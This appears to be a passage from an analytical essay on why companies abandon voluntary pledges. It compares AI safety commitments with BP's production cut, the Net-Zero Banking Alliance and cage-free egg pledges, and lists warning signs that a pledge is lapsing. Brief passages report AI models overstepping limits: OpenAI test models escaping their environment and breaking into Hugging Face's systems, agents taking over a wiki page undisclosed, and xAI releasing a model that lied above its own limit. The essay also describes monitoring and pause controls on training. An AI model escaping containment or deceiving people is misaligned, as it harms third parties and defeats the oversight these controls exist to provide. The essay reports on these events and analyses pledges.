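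The stated reason was partly convincing, because Europe was short of gas and more production would help a little. But BP reported an underlying profit of $28 billion for 2022 and raised its dividend by 10%, so it could have afforded to stick to the plan. Mark van Baal, who leads the activist shareholder group Follow This, told Fortune (2023) that oil companies were "back in their comfort zone". He said that in late 2019 Bernard Looney, BP's incoming chief executive, had persuaded him to withdraw a shareholder resolution by offering to work with him on climate action. If so, BP's climate plans had helped it avoid a shareholder resolution before it had delivered much on them.

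*BP drops target to cut oil and gas output by 2030* (Bousso, 2024), published on 7 October 2024, cited three sources who said that BP had abandoned its 25% production cut to win back investors. BP did not announce this until February 2025. For more than four months, the target officially remained in force, though according to these sources the company no longer meant to meet it.

Under the new plan, BP would produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with 2.6 million in 2019. It could no longer realistically cut emissions from that oil and gas by 20–30%, because those emissions depend mostly on how much it extracts. Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment* (2025) notes that BP's shares had lagged behind those of its rival Shell, and the activist investor Elliott had been pressing for change. BP's shares fell by 1.7% on the day of the announcement,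 TerraDaily reports. BP said in April that its chairman would step down, according to Fortune's *BP chair Helge Lund bows out as oil giant ditches renewable strategy* (2025).

BP only slightly weakened its target for cutting emissions from its own operations, from 50% to 45–50%, according to Argus Media. Energy companies can often cut these emissions by fixing leaks and running equipment more efficiently, which may save money. BP dropped its production target, which would have meant giving up income from its main business.

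### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

BP could change its mind alone. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a promise that banks made together, and it fell apart faster.

A United Nations environment body convened the alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to bring the emissions from everything they finance to net zero by 2050. They also had to set targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining, starting with the most polluting industries. Membership eventually grew to more than 140 banks.

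Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By 7 January 2025 the other five of the six largest American banks had followed: Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan. Republican state officials had been investigating for two years whether the banks' climate promises broke the law. The banks generally didn't give this as their reason for leaving, and said they would continue their climate work independently.

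The largest Canadian banks also left in January. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to stop requiring banks to align their lending with a 1.5 °C limit on global warming. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. Barclays said the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank, because most of the global banks had left. At the end of August the alliance suspended its work and asked its members whether it should stop having members and only provide guidance. It closed on 3 October 2025, four and a half years after it began.

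Barclays' explanation is probably the most useful part of this story for judging AI pledges. The alliance had no clause releasing a bank if its competitors left, but some banks acted as if it did. Each departure gave the remaining banks more reason to leave, much as a competitor's weaker safeguards can trigger the exceptions in AI companies' safety frameworks.

In February 2025, Wells Fargo dropped its net-zero goal for the emissions it finances, but other banks kept their own targets after the closure. The closure ended the members' shared deadline for setting targets, which had given outsiders an easy way to compare banks.

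### Cage-free eggs

Food companies have a much better record with cage-free pledges, which are promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In 2015, McDonald's promised to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and it finished in the United States about two years early.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups founded by the Humane League, publishes the most widely used count of fulfilled pledges. In recent years it has reported that companies have fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges whose deadlines have passed.

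This figure calls for some caution because the people who did the counting also campaigned for the pledges, and a high success rate helps them raise money. They also rely largely on what companies report. But much of their work is finding companies that have broken their word, so they have little reason to overlook one. A bigger problem is that the count gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a supermarket giant. Several of the largest American grocers had deadlines in 2025 and were far behind. Kroger had already replaced its promise to go fully cage-free by 2025 with a lower target and a later date.

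According to government figures, about one in eight American laying hens lived outside cages in 2016, and about two in five did in 2024. That's a large increase, but much less than American companies would need to meet all their pledges. Some of the increase is due to laws such as California's, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens.

The campaigners didn't move on once a company had made its promise. They usually work like this:

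1. They record the pledge and its deadline in a public database.
2. As the deadline approaches, they ask the company what share of its eggs is cage-free.
3. They publish lists of companies that have made progress and companies that won't answer.
4. If a company still doesn't act, they target it with protests, advertisements and complaints on social media, often until it publishes a new plan.

Under this system, a target can't easily disappear, because a company that stops reporting ends up on a list. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that companies with more press coverage about greenhouse gases met their emissions targets more often and let fewer of them disappear.

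The campaigns' effect on the 90% rate is harder to determine. A restaurant can buy cage-free eggs at a known, somewhat higher price, but an airline can't buy a long-haul jet without emissions. The pledge is also easy to check in principle, because an egg either came from a caged hen or it didn't. Nobody has compared similar pledges with and without campaigners behind them, so the rate may be high in large part because campaigners chose an achievable demand.

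### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like corporate sustainability pledges, AI safety pledges are voluntary, costly to keep and hard for outsiders to check, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

The first practical lesson is to list pledges when companies make them and then follow every one. A list compiled in 2026 from companies' current websites would leave out any pledges they had stopped mentioning, repeating the mistake of counting only the 721 companies with a known result. Zhu found that when companies revise their safety frameworks, they often leave weakened commitments out of their own accounts of the changes, which makes it more important to list pledges from the start.

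Responsible Care is also a reason to look at companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only the White House signatories. The average score, just over half, measures how much those companies had documented, but not whether signing made any difference. If developers that did not sign adopted bug bounties and watermarks just as quickly, the pledges may have achieved little.

The comparison is also weaker because there are very few AI companies. One company among the 16 White House signatories shifts the success rate by about six percentage points, while one among Jiang and colleagues' 1,041 shifts it by a tenth of a point. The leading AI developers also watch one another closely, so their decisions aren't independent. Six American banks left their alliance within about a month, and counting them as six independent broken pledges would overstate the evidence.

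AI also changes much faster. A tonne of carbon dioxide was the same in 2012 and 2020, so a company had little excuse for rewriting its target between those years. A safety framework from 2023 may describe tests that today's models pass easily, so counting only unchanged pledges as kept would mean counting sensible updates as failures.

The most serious difference is probably that AI safety has no agreed measure. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government had started collecting figures on toxic releases two years before the programme began. There is no comparable register of how dangerous AI models are. Assessors can check whether a company published a report or opened a bounty, but Responsible Care's members took many similar steps too.

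The emissions targets give a rough starting estimate of how likely a company is to keep an AI pledge with a date and a clear result, such as marking all images by a certain day. About 61% of companies reported meeting their targets, and the figure rises to about 72% if it includes the disappeared targets that companies would probably have met. A higher estimate makes sense if a persistent group of outsiders is checking, as with the egg pledges. The sample contains companies with better environmental records than most, so a lower estimate may be right for a company that signed mainly because everyone else did.

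These cases don't show how often companies break promises to pause. The BP and banking alliance pledges are famous because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often sustainability pledges fail. An emissions target also requires a company to give something up nearly every year, so it becomes clear fairly early whether the company is serious, while a promise to pause may go untested for years.

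## Why the measure loses in internal decisions

A company can stop doing what it promised without anyone deciding to stop. Suppose Brightwater puts two engineers on its watermark in January. In February it lends one of them to a product that is behind schedule. In April the other asks for a week of chip time to find out why the watermark fails on small pictures, but a manager gives the week to a team with a launch in May. In June the new image generator is ready except for the watermark, and everyone agrees to add it in the first update, but that update fixes a crash instead. Nobody at Brightwater opposes watermarks, and each decision is defensible when it is made.

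If a measure faces eight internal decisions in a year and has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has only a 43% chance of surviving them all.

### A rule for a single decision

A manager who thinks only of the company's interests will keep a measure if

s × H + G + p × F > C + R

The letters stand for these amounts, all for one year:

- H is the harm the measure can be expected to prevent, and s is the share of it that the company counts, because it would pay for that part or because its managers care.
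- G is goodwill, meaning what the trust of customers, staff and officials is worth.
- F is the fine for dropping the measure, and p is the chance of having to pay it.
- C is the running cost.
- R is the revenue the company loses by keeping the measure.

Here is the rule applied to Brightwater's watermark, with invented numbers in millions of dollars a year:

| | No fine | With a fine |
|---|---|---|
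| Harm avoided that Brightwater counts (5% of $10 million) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goodwill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected fine avoided (20% chance of $10 million) | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total for keeping it | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Running cost | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lost revenue | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total against | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Choice | Drop it | Keep it |

The watermark prevents $10 million of harm and costs Brightwater $2.6 million, so people as a whole are better off with it. Without a fine, Brightwater drops it because the company ignores 95% of the harm. With the fine, Brightwater keeps the watermark, even though it prevents no more harm than before.

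If Brightwater has a 20% chance of paying the fine, the fine has to exceed $6.5 million. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's law on safety frameworks allows for one violation, would be too small even if Brightwater were certain to pay it. A fine of that size matters even less to the leading developers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares it with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026, or more than $1 million every half hour.

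OpenAI's text watermark fits the rule quite well, since the company makes it the default only in the EU, where the law requires marking. OpenAI also gave technical reasons for limiting the default to the EU, so the risk of a fine may not be the only cause.

Managers rarely tabulate the costs and benefits of a safety measure, and if they did, some of the numbers would be much more certain than others. The running cost appears on the payroll, while the avoided harm is a guess about events that won't happen if the measure works. A manager who trusts only the more certain numbers will therefore drop too many safety measures, even without being selfish.

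### What ethics staff ran into

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Their job was to find problems, such as a model that works worse for some groups, and persuade product teams to fix them. Most of their colleagues were friendly about it. Sam (a pseudonym) said that nobody was antagonistic but "there was more just this pressure to get this thing out".

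Ethics work lost priority partly because product teams had to pay for it. Product managers controlled the time and the money, and companies often set nothing aside for ethics work. If a dataset needed new labels, the ethics staff sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for them out of its project budget, even though most of the benefit went to people outside the company.

If this is why measures lose, measures that also help the team that pays for them should do better. BP's record fits, since it mostly kept the target that could save it money and dropped the one that would have reduced its income. Some of the ethics staff had worked this out. One interviewee, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and told them she was there to help them make a better product.

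A second problem was that companies rewarded what they could measure. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why this is hard to avoid. A Brightwater engineer with a free afternoon, for example, might either make the image generator faster or find out why the watermark fails on small pictures. On a flat salary, the engineer might do some of each. If Brightwater pays a bonus for speed, the engineer will spend the afternoon on speed, and a larger bonus only strengthens that incentive. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do best to pay no bonus for the other tasks either.

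Many technology companies set priorities by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge teams on how much they contribute to them. One interviewee, an intern called James, had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Another interviewee, Dave, had once heard that getting the chief executive to make ethics a North Star metric would change everything.

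A numerical target would probably change a good deal, but it would also create problems. When ethics staff showed engineers tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Often nobody knew. An engineer who gets an arbitrary target may reach it and stop there.

The third obstacle was the launch date. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when almost any finding meant a delay. A former engineer called Morgan said that sometimes no vice president was willing to get in the way of somebody else's launch. The same advice caused less conflict early on, when a team could still change its design easily. If launch dates are the main problem, measures should fail mostly in the last weeks before a release, as the hurried tests of GPT-4o suggest.

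Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes a starker case. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. The company must have been working on the rule and the model at about the same time, so it could easily have written the exception into the rule, but it explained the exception only when it had a product to release.

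These interviews have limits. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed were mostly people whose advice product teams had sometimes ignored, and a product manager might say that some of that advice was bad. The one critic of this kind in the study, Siva, is not very convincing. A director at a large company, he said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that fairness issues rarely came up, but academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

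Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about this work. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some teams may never have heard the advice, rather than having rejected it.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, where safety researchers have more standing than a fairness team at a large software firm. But one safety team at OpenAI had trouble getting what the company had promised, even though the company's chief scientist led it.

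### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's earlier work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

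OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* pledged 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. "Compute" means computing power, in practice time on the expensive chips that train and run AI models. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

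The pledge specified an amount and a time period, which most AI pledges don't, but it was still hard to check. The phrase "secured to date" tied the amount to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promise wouldn't grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could in principle have counted alignment work elsewhere in the company.

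The schedule was unclear too. A source told Fortune that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20% (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented number), the team could have expected 200, 50 or as few as 10 of them in its first year.

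Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never kept the promise. They described how the team lost out:

1. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and the team's share was always far below 20%.
2. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute.
3. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.
4. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

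The pledge covered four years, so the company had to honor it through sixteen quarterly budgets and every request in between. A leader could refuse one request because a product needed the chips that month, without cancelling the pledge, and still believe that the team would eventually get its 20%.

The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. According to one source, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

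In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned days later. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and gave its roughly 25 members other work in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts.

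OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, had already answered Leike publicly. They said that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model, and that they wanted to put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That could be a good reason to change what the compute was for, but Kahn's account of their answer includes nothing about the 20%.

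The evidence is fairly strong that the team got much less compute than it expected. All six sources agreed on this, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

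This outcome most resembles a silent lapse. But the four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI may have devoted more to alignment through other teams. Asking the company for the total then could settle the matter.

### When a measure loses its defender

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him, lost his board seat, and never returned to work. According to these sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

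Both accounts may be partly true, but they lead to different remedies. If the team was doing well until it lost Sutskever, OpenAI could have helped by giving someone else the same authority. If the team never had enough compute, even a cofounder's support hadn't secured it, and the promise needed a fixed place in the budget.

Measures at ordinary technology companies can lose their defenders for more mundane reasons. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. James, an intern, had three bosses in three months. The job also drives people away. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected that he would be the one telling teams to stop a launch, with no protection if they objected.

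Staff who leave can take knowledge with them. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of advanced AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Those who stayed would have found it harder to know what the company had promised, let alone insist on it. Departures can also result from a measure losing priority, as Leike's seems to have done, so a departure that comes first isn't always the cause.

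### Share buybacks that never happened

Nobody outside OpenAI could count the team's chips, so the public could not detect the shortfall until insiders revealed it. Sociologists call this kind of gap between what organisations announce and what they do *decoupling*, and have studied it since the 1970s.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed the idea in 1977 from their work on schools. A school needs the approval of governments and parents, so it adopts the standards and procedures they expect. But the head teacher who announces a new method isn't usually in the classroom, and teachers may carry on much as before, so the school gets the approval without the disruption. Nobody has to lie, because the head may sincerely believe that the teachers are using the method.

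Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of gap in 2012. In one, an organisation doesn't carry out its policy, as when Brightwater announces a watermark and leaves it off half its pictures. In the other, it carries out the policy but this does little for the policy's stated purpose, as when Brightwater marks every picture and no chat app shows the mark. Bromley and Powell argued that the second kind has become more common because outsiders now check whether organisations follow their policies and treat it as a moral failure if they don't. The second kind is most likely where results are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety. A company under such scrutiny might publish many evaluations but very little about whether they made anyone safer.

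The first kind of gap is hard to study in large numbers because organisations don't advertise it. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, got around this by studying share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. This returns cash to investors, who usually welcome it. A buyback plan gives a number of shares but no date, so a company can announce a plan, benefit from the rise in its share price, and then buy few shares or none.

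Westphal and Zajac followed large American corporations for six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Companies were more likely to abandon their plans to return cash to investors if their top executives had more power over the board. They were also more likely to do so if powerful people there had learned, from experience or through their contacts, that a company could get away with it. Executives had something to gain, since they could spend the cash they kept as they liked.

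In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied ten years of data from over 400 corporations under pressure to tie executives' pay to long-term results. They found that investors rewarded companies for adopting long-term pay plans even if the companies never used them. Adopting a plan also made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced the chief executive's power over the board. If the same holds for AI pledges, an empty promise can do harm by making a stronger rule seem unnecessary.

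Still, most companies that announce buybacks seem to mean it. In a 2009 report on buyback research, headlined *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*, the finance professor David Ikenberry says that phantom programmes are rare. A company may also have a good reason to stop buying, such as a sudden need for cash. A buyback plan is closer to permission than to a promise, so it is easier to abandon honestly than a pledge with a date.

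OpenAI's case fits the finding about boards. After Altman's return, Sutskever and several others who had voted to remove him left the board, and most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute then got worse. But Sutskever was both a board member and the head of the team, so we can't tell which of his roles mattered more.

### Can an empty promise fill up later?

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen took a more hopeful view of gaps between what companies say and what they do in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an essay on corporate social responsibility. They argued that a company often has to talk about a goal before it knows how to reach it. Once the goal is public, employees can cite it in meetings, critics can complain about the gap, and the company may slowly move closer to the goal. If outsiders punish every gap as hypocrisy, companies may learn to promise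 only what they already do.

This is a real drawback of strict assessment. Anthropic's hopes for its safety roadmap rest on the same idea. Even the 20% pledge had some effect of this kind, because it provided a figure that Leike's team could cite and journalists could check, although the team still didn't get the promised chips.

OpenAI gave its pictures a sturdier mark in May 2026, less than three months before the EU's marking duty was due to take effect, so the law explains the improvement at least as well as the pledge does.

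A promise helps most when someone inside the company can use it and someone outside keeps asking about it. In Ali and colleagues' interviews, the ethics staff could cite their companies' published principles but still had to rely on diplomacy and friendly managers. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses, and most of them preferred this. An aspirational pledge probably needs a procedure like this before it changes much.

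### Rivals, investors and a pause that happened anyway

Some safety measures drive away more customers when competitors don't adopt them, as OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users suggested about its text watermark. Companies can reduce this loss by adopting the measure together, but under a voluntary agreement each can still win customers by being the first to stop. A law that fines any company without the measure removes that temptation. Companies should therefore tend to drop such measures at around the same time, as banks did with their climate promises, and resume them once a law covers everyone.

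In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's current chief scientist describes a similar conflict (Pachocki, 2026). He doubts that greatly speeding up AI research is right for the field as a whole, but his company is working towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He wants safety rules that bind everyone, and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until such rules exist.

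In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued, in Gallagher's summary, that training the best models costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and chip owners who provide the money won't accept safety promises that reduce their returns. A company that began with safety as its main aim therefore has to act like any other business or lose its place at the frontier. Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety frameworks "once they become inconvenient". Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

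Events in the summer of 2026 are harder to fit into this argument. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response:

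- OpenAI stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold without giving a date for resuming it.
- It required automated monitoring of all such training and testing in which models at or above a certain capability use tools.
- If the monitoring raises a top-level alarm and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

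This pause stopped training, unlike the pause in internal use that OpenAI described elsewhere that year. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This share can't be compared with the 20% figure from 2023, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) points out. The same article reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, although the company doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030 and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

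Safety got the chips this time partly because the harm had reached OpenAI itself and another company that knew about it, so OpenAI had much more to lose. The new rules also changed who had to ask for compute. The Superalignment team had to request chips that other teams wanted, whereas under the 2026 rules, a team that wants to train a powerful model with tools has to accept the monitoring as a condition. With a safety measure of that kind, no one has to argue for its budget again every quarter.

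Defenders of the investor argument can reply that another break-in would frighten shareholders more than a short delay would. The pause was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If the other models had started with about three and a half times as many chips as the Astra-class models, OpenAI's total use wouldn't have fallen. OpenAI was already releasing Astra by early September.

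Visibility may also have mattered, since OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company hadn't disclosed it.

The investor argument can't be tested if its defenders can count every costly safety measure as good for business. A fair test would be whether companies keep a measure that is expensive, protects mainly outsiders, and isn't required by law. If several leading companies did so for years, Hermle and Leicht would be wrong. Evidence from two weeks after a break-in comes too early to show this.

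Meta offers another partial test of the claim that investors are the main obstacle to safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can't overrule him. If the claim were right, Meta should have more freedom to be careful than its rivals, but its safety scores are mostly lower. This counts only against the simplest version of the claim, because a founder can want the same things as investors.

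### Records that would separate the explanations

Under most of these explanations, outsiders would see the same result, a promise that the company didn't keep. Internal records could show which explanations apply. For the 20% pledge, the most useful records would be OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets from July 2023 to May 2024 and every compute request it refused, with the date and reason.

| What the records might show | What it would suggest |
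|---|---|
| The team got very little from the first quarter, and nobody had planned how to reach 20%. | The promise was decoupled from practice from the start. |
| The team's share was adequate until November 2023 and then fell. | The team lost its defender. |
| The refusals came mostly in the weeks before product launches. | Launch dates won a series of separate decisions. |
| Leaders refused requests because of a funding round or a rival's new model. | Investors or competitors left little room. |
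| The share rose slowly, and the team won arguments by citing the pledge. | The public promise was pulling practice upward. |

Kahn's sources make the last pattern unlikely in this case. The other four could overlap, since a team with no one to defend it will probably lose more chips before a launch. The stated reasons would also need careful reading, because a company can more easily write "we need the chips for the launch" than "we never meant to give you these".

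Where such records stay secret, the next best evidence is a comparison in which only one thing changes. OpenAI's text watermark comes close to this, because the company and the tool are the same but the laws differ. A similar study could compare two safety teams in one company, one with a fixed budget and one that has to request its budget each quarter, to see which still has its staff and compute two years later.

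## Signs that a pledge is losing priority

Outsiders rarely see a compute budget or a refused request, but they can see a late report or a new footnote in a policy. Anthropic's footnote about rivals, for example, was public for sixteen months before the company dropped its general promise to pause. However, companies also miss deadlines and lose staff while keeping their pledges, and nobody has measured how much more often this happens before a pledge lapses.

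### Eight signs and where to look for them

The signs below are listed roughly in the order they appear. The first may be present on the day a company makes its pledge. Staff departures often come late but can happen at any time.

| Sign | Where to look | How often | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No named owner or budget | The pledge and the company's safety framework | Once at the start, then with each new version | The company has put someone in charge without saying so publicly. |
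| A missed publication date | The company's blog, model cards and roadmap | On the due date and a month later; for safety reports, on launch day | The company announced a new date and a reason beforehand. |
| "Will" becomes "aim to" | Two dated copies of the policy, compared word by word | With each new version, and monthly in case the company replaces a file without saying so | The firm wording has moved to another document. |
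| A new exception or competitor clause | Footnotes, definitions and appendices | With each new version | The clause covers a case the old text overlooked, and a fixed minimum still applies. |
| A product called a "preview" | Launch posts and the list of who can use the product | At each launch | It really is a limited test, with few users. |
| A page removed | A web archive or a page-monitoring service | Weekly, by an automatic check | The company redesigned its site and moved the page. |
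| Survey questions left unanswered | Published surveys and replies to letters | With each edition | The company never answered before, or its lawyers limit public statements ahead of a share sale. |
| Responsible staff leaving | News reports and the person's own posts | Monthly | Ordinary turnover, and a successor with the same authority starts soon. |

The lack of an owner is the weakest of these signs. Nearly all pledges lack one, so it can't help predict which will lapse.

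Changes in wording are probably the most useful sign. Someone at the company had to write the new words, and anyone with two dated copies can prove the change. The company's own summary of changes is unreliable, since Zhu found that such summaries left out most of the changes that weakened a pledge.

The number of users matters much more than a label like "preview" or "experimental", because companies apply such labels to very different releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while Google opened its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people within days.

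An unanswered survey is more informative if the company used to answer. In 2026 four companies didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey for its safety index. xAI was one of them, for the first time since the index began. That change needs an explanation, but it isn't evidence about any particular pledge.

### How much warning the signs gave

The next table applies this list to cases described earlier, including two from the sustainability pledges. "Confirmation" means the date when the company, or insiders speaking to the press, made clear what had happened to the measure.

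| Measure | First visible sign | Confirmation | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text watermark (a plan, not a pledge) | Mid-2023: OpenAI still hasn't presented the work, as Aaronson had said it would | August 2024 | About a year |
| OpenAI's 20% of compute for alignment | November 2023: Sutskever, who co-led the team, loses his board seat | May 2024 | Six months |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o | May 2024: the model launches without its full safety report | July 2024 | Two months |
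| OpenAI's promise of more testing time | **No early sign** | April 2025 | – |
| Anthropic's general promise to pause | 15 October 2024: footnote 18 | 24 February 2026 | 16 months |
| Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025: an "experimental" launch without a report | 3 April 2025 | Nine days |
| xAI's limit on models that lie | **No early sign** | August 2025, a week after the pledge | – |
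| Safety frameworks from Mistral and Z.ai | February 2025: both miss the Seoul deadline | None by mid-2026 | 16 months and counting |
| Google's open-source bug bounty | March 2026: stricter demands for proof | 1 October 2026 | Six months |
| BP's cut in oil and gas production | February 2023: the target falls from 40% to 25% | February 2025 | Two years |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | December 2024: Goldman Sachs leaves | October 2025 | Ten months |

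Nine of the eleven cases have a visible sign, but a sign that comes before the confirmation may still come too late to prevent anything. OpenAI had already hurried its tests when GPT-4o launched without a full report, and Gemini's users already had the model when people noticed that its report was missing. One of Kahn's sources said the alignment team had been short of compute from the start. In these cases the sign could have exposed the problem sooner, but it couldn't have warned anyone in advance.

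BP's first cut, Goldman's exit and Google's stricter rules all came while the relevant measure was still at least partly in force. Anthropic's footnote did too, but it was also the change that made the pledge conditional. The footnote gave sixteen months of warning, which were mostly wasted because many people still believed the pause was binding.

Some of these signs are also obvious only in hindsight. In November 2023, few observers could have concluded from the fight over OpenAI's board that a research team would soon run short of chips.

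### What a resignation is worth

Staff departures get far more attention than footnotes. In February 2026, several people left the leading AI companies within days of one another. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that they included researchers who built safety guardrails.

Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*, he warned in his resignation letter of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Many commentators suggested that he left because of compromises on safety. Fifteen days after he resigned, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

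The resignation came before that decision but is only weak evidence that the decision was coming. Sharma's warning is too general to tie to a particular pledge, and Anthropic must have been working on such a large rewrite well before he left.

The same month, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title "chief futurist", according to The Next Web. xAI cofounders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba posted friendly farewells, but Elon Musk gave the impression that he had pushed them out. According to Tech Brew (2026), turnover at big technology companies isn't abnormal, but so many prominent exits at once point to a wider ethical problem.

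Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had a much larger audience. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

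Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. His account is therefore credible evidence of pressure inside the company, but not of a broken promise.

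*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company replied at once, but two current Anthropic employees did, although they had jobs to lose. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and stressed that he was speaking only for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. His explanation supports the account of rivalry that Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause.

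David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Public reports of this kind are one of the White House commitments. On 3 October he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster.

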